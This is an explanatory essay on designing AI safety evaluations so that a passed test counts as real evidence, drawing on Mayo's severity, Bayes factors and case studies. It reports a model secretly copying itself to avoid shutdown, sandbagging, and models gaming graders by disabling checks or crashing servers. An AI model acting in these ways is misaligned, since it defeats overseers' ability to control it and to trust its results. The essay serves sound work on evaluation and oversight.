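# Making AI safety tests hard enough that a pass is evidence

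## When a passed test is evidence of safety

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence system can do a certain kind of harm, tends to do it, or will do it when somebody tries to make it. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of it, or agents, which use such a model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers evaluate a model before they release it, and outside testers sometimes do so too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a meeting of scientists, developers and officials from 13 countries, notes that these evaluations determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

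A safety demonstration is a test whose passing result is offered as evidence that a system or safeguard is acceptably safe. The pass is evidence only if an unsafe system or safeguard would have been less likely to pass than a safe one, and the result alone doesn't show whether that is true.

### What evaluators test

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) draws the usual distinction between capabilities, what a model can do, and propensities, how it tends to behave. To test a capability, an evaluator gives the model tasks, such as solving virology problems or breaking into a computer network, and scores its attempts. A low score is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, having a capability, from performance, displaying it successfully. A competent model can still perform badly, perhaps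 because the evaluator's prompt was clumsy or a tool was missing. Elicitation is the effort to bring out such a hidden capability.

To test a propensity such as lying or flattery, the evaluator puts the model in situations where it could act that way and counts how often it does. Propensity testing is less mature than capability testing. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), most evaluation has measured capabilities, and the usual indicators of propensity are simple averages of some tendency.

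A safeguard test starts from the assumption that the model has a dangerous capability, and examines whatever stands between that capability and a user who wants it: the model's training to refuse, for instance, or a filter that screens its answers. The tester plays the opponent. Red teaming means deliberate attempts to elicit harmful outputs. Developers set both their own staff and outside specialists to it before a release, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes, and publish the findings in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it should refuse. For *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), jailbreak testing is a statistical matter: how often, and under which transformations of a request, does the model give way? In the set-up it describes, one model generates or rewrites the attacks, the target model answers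 them, and a further model judges whether each answer amounts to a jailbreak. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate. (The borders between these kinds of test are not fixed. *Safe for Whom?* files jailbreak-style prompting under capability evaluation.)

A pass on any such test means that the model did not solve the task, the lie did not turn up, or the attack did not get through. Evaluators usually cannot look inside the system to find out why. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), practically all useful assessments are behavioural at present, because researchers do not understand the insides of models well enough to judge their safety that way. The worst behaviour an assessment finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model might do, as *The Singapore Consensus* puts it, and current tests cannot rule out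 a given harmful capability or behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus* cites OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-4o in April 2025, which reportedly missed the model's excessive sycophancy, a readiness to flatter and agree. GPT-4o went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. The paper also cites a large red-teaming competition in the same year that found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems already on the market.

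### Popper, Mayo and severity

The problem of telling a meaningful pass from an empty one is older than AI. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory is corroborated by surviving serious attempts to refute it, and that agreement with the data counts for little if the theory would have agreed with any data. One of his examples of such a theory was Freudian psychoanalysis, which could explain the presence or absence of a trait equally well. The psychologist Paul Meehl illustrated the idea with weather forecasts. One forecaster predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, the fourth and the seventh. A 30-day month has about a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days. The vaguer forecast fits 4,060 of them and the precise one fits only one, so the precise forecast is far more impressive if it comes true.

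Popper called the quality of such a test its severity. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, who has spent much of her career trying to define severity, judges in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that Popper never defined it adequately. In her sense, severity is the probability that a test would have exposed a claim as false if the claim were false. The severity requirement has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, agreement with a claim is no evidence for it if the method was practically certain to produce that agreement and had little or no capacity to find the claim's flaws. Mayo calls such cases "bad evidence, no test".

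A scandal at Duke University shows what the weak form excludes. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 cancer patients signed up for trials of chemotherapy chosen by a statistical model. Its developers, Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, said it could predict how a patient would respond. The proper check on such a model is to hold back part of the data and see how well the model predicts it. A student who had worked on the project objected that the developers had removed more than half of the samples and kept only those that fitted best. When two researchers at another cancer centre applied the same methods without mixing the held-back data into the rest, the predictions were no better than chance. The original check followed a real procedure and used real data, but the model could not have failed it.

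Under the strong form, passing a test is evidence for a claim if the test was highly capable of finding flaws in the claim and found few or none. Mayo illustrates this with body weight. Before a trip abroad, Mayo steps on three scales, which agree and all register an extra three pounds when Mayo picks up three one-pound books. After the trip, all three show a gain of about four pounds and still respond correctly to the books. It would take a preposterous coincidence for every scale to work on objects of known weight and mislead only on the unknown one. The books matter because they show that the scales would have registered a difference if there had been one. In an AI evaluation, a system with a known flaw can serve the same purpose.

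Severity applies to a claim, given a test and its result, and not to the test alone. Mayo stresses this in a 2022 blog post, *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)*, and a later article, Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2025), gives a numerical example. A cooling plant is supposed to discharge water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 100 readings average 152, with a standard error of one degree. The claim that the true temperature is above 150 passes with a severity of about 0.98, because if the water were at 150 or cooler, the average would have been lower than 152 at least about 98% of the time. The severity is 0.84 for the claim that the temperature is above 151, and only 0.16 for the claim that it is above 153, so the same readings hardly test that last claim. In AI evaluations, it is similarly easy to move from a modest claim to a much broader one that the test hardly supports. If a chatbot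 withstands a thousand single-message attacks in English, that is decent evidence that it resists attacks of that kind, but rather little evidence that it resists jailbreaks in general.

### How much a pass is worth

Two numbers describe how a pass-or-fail test behaves. The detection rate, q1, is the probability that the test produces a failure when the system is unsafe. The false alarm rate, q0, is the probability that it produces a failure when the system is acceptably safe. A safe system therefore passes with probability 1 − q0 and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a convenient form in terms of odds:

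odds of safety after a pass = odds of safety before × (1 − q0) / (1 − q1)

The fraction on the right is the pass factor, the amount by which a pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe. If the pass factor is 1, a pass doesn't change those odds.

Suppose an evaluator has no view on whether a system is safe, so the odds start at 1 to 1, and there are two tests the system might pass.

| | Test A | Test B |
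|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 99% | 90% |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 95% | 10% |
| False alarm rate (q0) | 1% | 10% |
| Detection rate (q1) | 5% | 90% |
| Pass factor | 1.04 | 9 |
| Probability of safety after a pass | 51% | 90% |
| Probability of safety after a failure | 17% | 10% |

A pass on Test A is nearly worthless as evidence of safety, because it raises the probability that a system is safe from 50% to only 51%. A pass on Test B raises it to 90%. Test A still looks better to anyone who tries the tests only on safe systems, since it almost never fails one, while Test B wrongly fails one in ten.

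A failure multiplies the odds by q0/q1 instead. For Test B that is one ninth, so a system that fails it has a 10% chance of being safe. This is strong evidence of a problem, but the final verdict should also depend on how likely the system was to be safe before the test. If 95% of the systems that come to Test B are safe, about two thirds of its failures will be false alarms, so a failure is a reason to investigate a system but not yet to condemn it. A failure on Test A is also informative, because unsafe systems fail it five times as often as safe ones. Evaluators who remember the occasional system that Test A caught may come to trust its passes as well, even though those deserve no trust.

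A test's detection rate affects its pass factor much more than its false alarm rate does. Removing every false alarm from Test B would raise its pass factor only from 9 to 10, while raising its detection rate from 90% to 99% would raise the pass factor to 90. The pass factor can never exceed 1/(1 − q1), so passing a test that catches half of unsafe systems can at best double the odds of safety, even if the test never flags a safe one. Difficulty alone does not make a pass evidence of safety. If only a tenth of safe systems and a tenth of unsafe systems pass a test, its pass factor is 1.

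The evidence from passes on separate tests multiplies as long as the tests miss unsafe systems for unrelated reasons. It would take more than fifty independent passes on tests like Test A to match one pass on Test B. Fifty similar benchmarks (standardised sets of test questions) are unlikely to be independent, because an unsafe system that passes one will tend to pass the others.

The pass factor also shows how much a test contributed to confidence that a system is safe, which the probability of safety alone does not show. Suppose an evaluator was already 95% sure that a system was safe. A pass on Test A raises that to 95.2%. A developer could then truthfully report that the system has passed its safety test and is 95% likely to be safe, even though the test added almost nothing to that number. Mayo makes the general point that a claim can be probable, in any sense of the word, and still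 be terribly tested.

### Is severity anything more than Bayesian updating?

The calculations above are Bayesian, meaning they treat the probability of safety as a degree of belief and revise it as results come in. Mayo belongs to a rival school, the error statisticians, who use probability to describe how often a method goes wrong and generally do not assign probabilities to hypotheses. Whether severity requires the error-statistical view is still disputed.

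Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) argue in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* that severity matters to Bayesians when they choose hypotheses and design an experiment. In a severe test, the competing hypotheses make specific and clearly different predictions, so the experimenter can expect strong evidence one way or the other. The three concede that severity makes no difference to the Bayesian assessment of data already in hand. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, which says that an experiment's evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, so results that could have occurred but did not are irrelevant.

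Van Dongen and colleagues give the example of an imaginary trial of two treatments for traumatised veterans. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate of one treatment below 50% and the other above 50%. A specific hypothesis puts the rates at 20–30% and 70–80%. Suppose the results fit both hypotheses perfectly. The specific hypothesis gets a Bayes factor of 4.37 with four patients per treatment, while the vague one gets 3.89 with twenty. (The pass factor is one kind of Bayes factor.) The specific hypothesis predicts a narrower range of success rates, so results that fit it support it more strongly, and the Bayes factor reflects this without a separate notion of severity. On the conventional scale they use, a factor of 9 counts as moderate evidence, just short of strong, and Test A's 1.04 counts as anecdotal.

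They also use the cooling plant to criticize Mayo's version directly. If the normal temperature were 100 degrees instead of 150, a reading of 152 would clearly call for emergency measures, yet the claim that the water is above 153 would still have a severity of 0.16. Mayo replies that a reading some 50 standard errors above normal should first make one suspect the thermometer, and that anyone who infers 153 from a reading of 152 is following a procedure that is wrong 84% of the time. Mayo's argument seems stronger, because whether to act is a different question from whether there is good evidence for a particular temperature.

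Mayo's own objections are more serious for an evaluator. One is that Bayes factors don't account for selection. A drug company whose trial has failed can search through subgroups of patients until it finds one that appears to benefit. The Bayes factor for that benefit may be large, although the search was likely to find such a group even if the drug does nothing. Similarly, suppose an AI developer runs Test B up to ten times, each run gives an unsafe system an independent 10% chance of passing, and the developer reports only that the system passed. An unsafe system will then get its pass 65% of the time, and the pass factor drops from 9 to about 1.5. But a Bayesian who knows about the reruns can do this calculation as easily as an error statistician, and neither can do it if the report omits them. For pass-or-fail tests, the two sides disagree much less once q1 describes the whole procedure,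 including reruns.

The other objection is stronger. A Bayes factor compares a hypothesis with a chosen competitor, and the two may not cover all the possibilities. Van Dongen and colleagues say that a single white swan is enough to put "90% of all swans are white" to a stringent test if the alternative is that all swans are black. Mayo answers that one white swan hardly rules out the other ways the claim could be false, such as 30% of swans being white. Safety testers can make the same mistake. Suppose half of all unsafe systems have obvious flaws, which a test catches 99% of the time, and the other half have better hidden flaws, which it catches 5% of the time. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the pass factor is 90 against the obvious cases alone but only 1.9 against unsafe systems as a whole. An evaluator who had checked the test only on obvious cases would report 90 without knowing it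 was too high.

Still, the two camps agree on most of what an evaluator needs. Both hold that a pass is weak evidence if an unsafe system would probably have passed too. Both want the evaluator to work out, before running a test, how often it would mislead, which depends partly on the number of trials. Van Dongen and colleagues require an explicit alternative to the claim under test, and Mayo requires that alternative to cover every relevant way the claim could be false. An evaluator can satisfy both by listing the kinds of unsafe system that matter, estimating the test's detection rate for each, and giving the most weight to the lowest rate. Neither theory supplies those rates, so the evaluator has to estimate them by trying the test on systems with known flaws.

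### A severe test for predictive algorithms

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) applies Mayo's idea to algorithms that inform decisions about people. An algorithm meant to predict one thing, such as success at law school, may instead be predicting another, such as race. Coston's procedure starts from the hypothesis that the algorithm has this flaw, meaning that it predicts the forbidden quantity at least as well as the intended one. The algorithm passes only if the data reject that hypothesis. A flawed algorithm has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the detection rate is at least 95%. The procedure sets no limit on the false alarm rate, so Coston treats any result other than a pass as inconclusive, since a sound algorithm might also fail to pass if there were too little data.

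Coston tried the procedure on a simple statistical model that uses admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a law student's first-year marks will be above the median. For each person in the data, the procedure ranked how well the model predicted three measures of success and one forbidden quantity, either gender or race. The model passed for gender because gender was the worst predicted of the four for 45.7% of people and the best predicted for only 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best predicted for 91%. A second model, whose training was meant to remove information about race, did not pass for race either.

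That result depended on recalibrating the models' predictions. The dataset records 93% of the students as white, whereas about half have above-median marks, so a model's raw predictions can look like poor predictions of race merely because the base rates differ. Coston therefore recalibrates the predictions separately for race and for marks before comparing them. Without this step, the test would have been only slightly weaker, but both models would have passed for race.

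Coston also examined COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The procedure could not establish that the score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25. It also narrowly failed to establish that the score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston stresses that a pass would have been necessary but not sufficient for trusting the score, because re-arrest is a doubtful proxy for crime and an algorithm could pass this test while accurately predicting the wrong thing.

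## How a test comes to be passed whatever the system is like

A system passes a test by construction if it would have passed whether or not it was safe. The detection rate then equals the false alarm rate, and the pass factor is 1. Nobody needs to have rigged anything, and the people who ran the test may sincerely believe in it. The fault usually lies somewhere the final score doesn't show: in what the model could do, what it noticed, how the software recorded its answers, how the developer chose the version to release, or which dangers the test covered. Each of these faults leaves traces, and most are cheap to look for. (A result can also look clean just because there were too few trials.)

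### The model could not have done the harm anyway

A model that is too weak to carry out a harmful task will pass a test for that harm whether its safeguards are good, bad or missing. The pass is decent evidence that this model will not do this harm, but it is no evidence that the safeguards work. The developer may still rely on the same safeguards for its next, more capable model.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore want developers to publish two sets of results, with and without mitigations, the safeguards that a developer adds. The pre-mitigation evaluation measures what the model can do, using a version that refuses nothing. The post-mitigation evaluation measures whether the safeguards hold, using the version that the public gets. Some developers train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time,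 so they have to build an unguarded "helpful-only" model specially for the first evaluation. Together, the two evaluations give four possible verdicts.

| | Refuses dangerous requests | Complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even for anyone to download | Perhaps safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
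| **Dangerous capability found** | Perhaps safe on the company's own servers, if nobody can steal or modify the model | Not safe to release without stronger safeguards |

A test that only looks for harmful results can flag the bottom right-hand case, but it cannot tell the other three apart.

Outsiders seldom have access to an unguarded version. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the same researchers got round this by using chemistry questions that are relevant to weapons but mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, both got 70–75% of the questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it got only 45% of the questions right. The compliance rates alone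 would make o1 and Gemini look equally safe, although o1 knew much more that could help an attacker if its refusals failed. These models are now old, but the method still works.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a newer example. Beam is a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a pandemic virus. Ten had help from Beam and ten from Kimi K3, a rival open model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, probably because they could not turn the help they got into a workable plan. Kimi's safeguards are a poor explanation for its users' zeros, because Kimi refused at most 35.9% of the requests in BioTIER, a separate set of high-risk biological requests. Reflection concludes only that neither model gives novices material help,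 and the sample is so small that one Kimi user, who scored 56, accounts for most of that group's points.

The easiest way to check whether a model passed only because it couldn't do the task is to sort its unsuccessful responses into refusals and genuine attempts that failed. This requires no special version of the model. If nearly all are genuine attempts, the safeguards weren't tested. Sorting also catches the opposite mistake, in which refusals are taken for inability. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta once published hacking tests of models "without guardrails" that nevertheless kept refusing, so the scores may have understated what the models could do.

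The industry's main argument for safety used to be that its models were not capable enough to be dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported in early 2025 that companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify their releases, and quoted the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who expected such arguments to fail within a year. They have failed for specialist knowledge. When Reflection tested 13 open models on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, all of them scored at least 48%, against a reference score of 31% for human experts. Safety now depends more on safeguards, so it matters more whether a test actually challenges them.

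### The model never noticed its chance

In a propensity test, a model that overlooks its opportunity to misbehave gets the same score as one that sees it and declines.

This happened when Reflection tested whether Beam and several other models would weaken human control over themselves. The testers wrote 16 scenarios, each of which gave the model an ordinary job on a simulated computer and a separate chance to do something like disable its own scheduled shutdown or stop the logging of its actions. A second AI model simulated the computer for up to 60 turns, then read the whole transcript and graded it from 1 (no violation) to 10 (complete violation). Every model went through every scenario 20 times, and Reflection reported the share of runs graded 7 or higher.

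In one scenario, the model learns that its operators will shut it down for good before it can finish its job. Beam copied itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish the work, and told nobody. It had usually acknowledged beforehand that this was against the rules. This scenario alone gave Beam a violation rate of 0.3 across the three scenarios on unauthorised persistence. A rate of 0.3 over 60 runs is 18 violations, so Beam must have copied itself in most of this scenario's 20 runs, unless the grader discarded many of them.

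Several of the other models scored zero on the same scenario. The transcripts showed that they had never considered making a copy, because they had not noticed that the shutdown would cut their work short. Their zeros are therefore not evidence that they are safer than Beam, though they may be, and a slightly more attentive successor might do what Beam did. Reflection had a rule for discarding runs in which the model never reached the decision point, but the rule evidently did not catch models that had the relevant facts and failed to connect them.

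What gives this fault away is silence: the transcript contains no mention of the opportunity. A text search will find that in minutes. If the model's reasoning is hidden, an evaluator can give a fresh copy of the model the same files and ask whether the job will be done before the shutdown. A model that can't answer this has not shown restraint by scoring zero. (A model that notices too much, and recognises the scenario as a test, spoils the result in a different way.)

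Reflection used a stricter rule in another experiment, which tested whether an AI monitor could detect sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). The model read that showing advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion, then answered a question that it might therefore prefer to get wrong. Reflection collected 30 answers to each question with this threat and 30 without it. It used 18 of each to check whether the threat made a clear difference, and dropped the question if it did not. Otherwise, it scored the monitor on the remaining 12 of each. One comparison model, GLM-5.3-Flash, sandbagged too rarely for Reflection to measure the monitor's performance, so it received no score. The same rule would have replaced the other models' zeros for self-copying with blanks.

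### The equipment failed and the failure counted as good behaviour

Testing software has to label everything that comes back from a model, including error messages and blank replies. If it labels errors and blanks "did not comply", a technical failure raises the safety score.

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models try to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, 100 times each. An early draft reported a refusal rate of 42% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which would have been evidence that its safety training worked. Erdem then went through the full logs and found that Claude had never refused. All 91 recorded refusals were the same error message from Anthropic's overloaded servers. The errors had cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, and in the other 61 Claude broke into all three of the services on the target.

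The control program was at fault because it treated almost any error from Anthropic as a refusal, and it ended the run if one came after the first two steps. An overloaded server therefore added a refusal to Claude's record and stopped an attack that would probably have succeeded.

There were signs of this in the results. Claude usually got into either every service or none, and the runs that achieved nothing tended to stop after about three steps. Still, the quickest way to find such a fault is to read the raw text behind a few of the "refusals", and here reading one would have been enough to raise suspicion.

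How a published test treats missing answers is also worth checking. Reflection used three rules in one report. BioTIER counts an empty reply as a refusal. Reflection's own set of test conversations counts an incoherent reply as a failure, whether the request was harmful or harmless. In one of its biological agent tasks, Reflection left out attempts that timed out or crashed, and reported separately how many had finished. The last rule is the most neutral if few runs are missing.

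Under BioTIER's scoring rule, a model that returned a blank response to every request would score 100% on the harmful requests and zero on the harmless ones. Evaluators should therefore send some harmless requests through the same test setup to detect this kind of failure. Beam answered 97.2% of BioTIER's harmless requests, so a general breakdown cannot explain why it refused 64.6% of the harmful ones.

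### The grader accepted a shortcut

An automatic grader checks for something easy to detect as a proxy for what the evaluator cares about, and a model can sometimes produce the proxy alone. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US standards agency NIST, call this grader gaming in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. As NIST's *Background* explains, a measurement goes wrong when the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended.

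CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for such cases. In one, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that was setting off an internal check in a program. The model switched off the check without fixing the underlying problem, and passed. In another benchmark, models had to exploit a particular known flaw in a server, but the grader checked only for the effect, such as the server no longer responding. Several models instead overloaded the server until it crashed. Hamin and Edelman counted such successes in at least 4.8% of the logs from the server benchmark, compared with 0.2% for the bug-fixing one.

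When a high score is the reassuring result, a loophole can produce a pass that is not evidence of safety. In the server benchmark, a high score meant skill at hacking, so the loophole made the models look like better hackers than they were, which could at most cause a false alarm. If o4-mini had been asked to repair a security hole instead, a similar grader could have passed a program that was still open to attack.

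One warning sign is that different models solve the same few tasks in the same peculiar way, as they did in CAISI's server benchmark. The easiest check is to read transcripts of the passes, which evaluators tend to spend less time on than the failures. At CAISI, AI reviewers read the transcripts first. Each rates from 1 to 10 how confident it is that the model cheated, and an average of 5 or more counts as a detection. Staff then confirmed the successful cases by hand, though the reviewers may have missed others.

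Another check is to make the task impossible, so that any pass must have come through a loophole. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic did this to common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in most cases. Loopholes are often easy to close once found. The bug-fixing benchmark restores its test files before grading, so models that had tampered with them gained nothing. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that the server benchmark's developers closed two loopholes in a new version, and the agents' success rates fell.

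### The developer kept training until the tests passed

Developers save snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, during training. They run evaluations on many of these and use the results to decide what to train next. This is sensible engineering, but it can make a pass weaker evidence. If a developer keeps training until a checkpoint passes the tests and then releases that checkpoint, any model it releases will have passed.

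Some critics of system cards argue that this process could produce three kinds of model. The first is safe. The second has learned to behave well in the situations the tests cover but misbehaves in others. The third detects when it is being tested and behaves well only until the test ends. If the developer would have seen the same results from a deceptive model, the system card is no evidence against deception, however long it is.

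The argument combines two effects, which weaken the evidence from a pass by different amounts. The first is luck, which works as it did in the repeated runs of Test B in the previous section. With 50 unsafe checkpoints instead of ten runs, at least one will pass 99.5% of the time, and the pass factor is practically 1. This assumes that all 50 share the flaw. If training had cured some of them, and each checkpoint were equally likely to be cured, the first checkpoint to pass would deserve as much trust as if the developer had tested no others. But checkpoints from one training run have a lot in common, so a shared flaw is a realistic worry.

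The second effect is practice. Training on cases like those in the test makes an unsafe model more likely to pass. If its chance of passing rises from 10% to 80%, Test B's pass factor drops from 9 to about 1.1, even if the developer tests only one checkpoint.

Reflection used the same suite of conversations and agent tasks to track Beam's behaviour throughout safety training and to inform decisions about the launch. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in the suite's conversations, but only 64.6% on BioTIER, which the outside organisation SecureBio wrote. A gap between the tests that guided training and tests from elsewhere is a warning sign, but this one proves little, because BioTIER covers only biology and many of its requests concern legitimate research that somebody could exploit. Beam also came second out of 13 models on BioTIER, so that test is probably just harder.

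The usual remedy is to keep some evaluations out of all training decisions and run them once at the end. This guards against luck, because an unsafe model that got through 50 rounds of other tests still has only a 10% chance of passing a fresh Test B. It also guards against practice, provided the new cases differ in kind from the old ones. If they are just new examples of the same kind, a model that has learned the style of the test will pass them too.

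When a model fails a held-back test, a developer that has spent heavily on it is unlikely to discard it. The developer will train the model more and try again, and the held-back test then guides training like the others. Even three independent attempts would cut Test B's pass factor to 3.7. Human red-teamers are harder to train against than a fixed list of questions because they change their approach, but a developer can also keep retraining until its red-teamers run out of ideas. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will also behave well on a held-back test it recognises. Held-back evaluations therefore work well against luck and narrow practice if developers use them sparingly, but they don't protect against deception.

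Developers can better answer the charge of deception by pointing out that the discarded checkpoints are evidence too. A model that was hiding something would probably have slipped up at some stage, particularly early on, when it was less capable. This is plausible but far from certain, and outsiders can only weigh it if the developer publishes the earlier failures and what it changed after each. The easiest check is to ask how many earlier checkpoints the developer ran on the test behind each headline result. If nobody can answer, an evaluator can write a few dozen new cases after the developer has settled on the final checkpoint, and see whether the model passes them at a similar rate.

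### The scenario left out the danger that mattered

A test may work exactly as its designers intended and still miss the danger that matters. The best-documented example comes from banking.

In July 2011 the European Banking Authority, the EU's bank regulator, published a test of how 90 banks would cope with a recession lasting until the end of 2012. Its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) describes a scenario in which economic output was four percentage points below the forecast. A bank passed if its core capital, roughly the owners' money available to absorb losses, stayed above 5% of its assets, weighted by their risk. Eight banks fell short. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that specialised in lending to local authorities, passed easily. The regulator's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* show its ratio falling from 12.1% to 10.4%, more than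 twice the pass mark, and only 11 banks finished with a higher one.

Three months later Dexia was being broken up. On 17 October the European Commission (2011) provisionally approved the Belgian state's purchase of the group's Belgian bank for €4 billion, and the sale went through on the 20th. According to the *Commission Decision of 25 July 2012 on measure SA.34440 (12/C)* (2012), Dexia got into trouble because it had lent heavily to governments and local authorities that investors no longer trusted, and because it depended on unstable short-term funding. Investors stopped lending to it, large numbers of customers in Belgium and Luxembourg withdrew their deposits, and it had to turn to the central banks for emergency loans.

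The stress test could hardly have detected any of this. It made borrowing more expensive for the banks but did not examine whether they would run out of cash, a risk the regulator had said in March it was not specifically assessing, as ForexLive reported in *Tests Will Apply A More Restrictive Definition Of Core Tier 1 Capital*. The scenario also kept to the EU's commitment that no member state would default. Short-term interest rates jumped in the scenario, but in reality a sharp fall in rates that summer forced Dexia to find billions of euros in extra collateral.

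The Commission defended the test, arguing that Dexia's pass did not reflect badly on it because the market for government debt had deteriorated since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). The market had deteriorated, but a stress test is meant to examine what happens if things get worse, and the regulator had foreseen this danger. It had warned in its July report that knock-on effects, including trouble with funding, might matter more than the direct losses on government debt, and that the assessment of those losses left them out. The regulator's chairman, Andrea Enria, later conceded that the test had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how it treated government debt, according to City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*. Dexia was not the only such case. FIRSTonline reported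 that the European Court of Auditors examined three banks that had passed in 2011 and then needed government bailouts.

Reports often list omissions of this kind among their own caveats, as happened here, so the caveats are the first place to look. Checking for one requires only thinking through how the system is most likely to fail and working out which of the test's numbers that failure would change. A run on Dexia's deposits would have changed none of them.

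The same exercise is useful for AI. Anyone can download Beam's weights and train the model further, which Bowen and colleagues list as one way to remove a model's refusals. The original Beam's refusal score, however good, would stay the same if someone did this. A jailbreak test with an out-of-date list of attacks has the same defect, because its score would not change even if a newer attack worked every time.

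## Stating the claim and working out how many trials it needs

An evaluator can avoid all of these faults and still run too few trials to reveal anything. The evaluator can't calculate how many trials are needed from a claim as vague as "the model is safe", and first has to decide which harm the claim is about, how often the claim allows it to happen, what counts as one trial, and which results will count as a pass.

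### From "safe" to a harm rate

A test could support a claim such as: "When someone asks for help making a chemical weapon, the model gives usable help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers." The claim allows for some failures because a finite test cannot show that a model never fails. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves this for broad classes of systems. A model could fail on only a handful of inputs, and a tester who can only ask it questions would have to try a large share of all possible inputs to be fairly sure of finding one.

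Average failure rates are easier to estimate. Whatever goes on inside the model, the failure rate in a random sample of requests is evidence about the rate in the population the sample came from, though not about the rate in other populations. Wu and colleagues show that equally precise estimates for ten unrelated populations can take about ten times as many trials as an estimate for one, though fewer if the populations overlap.

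The claim should therefore also say where the requests come from, because those in common benchmarks may not resemble real attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that people had actually sent to chatbots. The benchmark requests scored about 0.18 against each other on a measure of textual similarity, but only 0.06 against the real messages. Most real messages are harmless, however, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

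The claim also needs an alternative hypothesis that describes the unsafe system the test has to catch. Kaur gives each hypothesis its own harm rate, for instance 1% for an unsafe system and 0.5% for an acceptable one. The unsafe rate should be the lowest rate that would still be unacceptable, because a test that catches a system at that rate will catch worse ones more easily. This partly meets Mayo's demand that the alternative cover every way the claim could be false.

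It is easy to choose the wrong unit for a trial. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the true rate probably lies between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to every prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. As Kaur points out, users receive responses, so the rate per response is what matters to them, and nobody can work it out from the card.

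### What a clean sheet rules out

Suppose an unsafe system does harm with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial without harm with probability 1 − p and through two with probability (1 − p)². Its chance of getting through all n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the harm rate is 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no harm in any trial falls below 5% after 299 trials. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, this takes 2,995 trials. Kaur compares such figures with the size of existing benchmarks. AdvBench, for example, has 520 prompts.

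| Harm rate of the unsafe system | Chance of a clean sheet in 520 trials | Clean trials needed to push that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

An AdvBench run with no failures is therefore good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100, weak evidence against 1 in 1,000, and almost no evidence against lower rates. Lower rates can still matter, because a model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would do harm about 100 times in a million requests of the relevant kind.

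The same formula also gives the highest harm rate compatible with seeing no harm in n trials. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described in a medical journal in 1983. For 520 trials with no harm, the exact upper bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, and a run with no harm on all of them would lower the bound to 0.14%.

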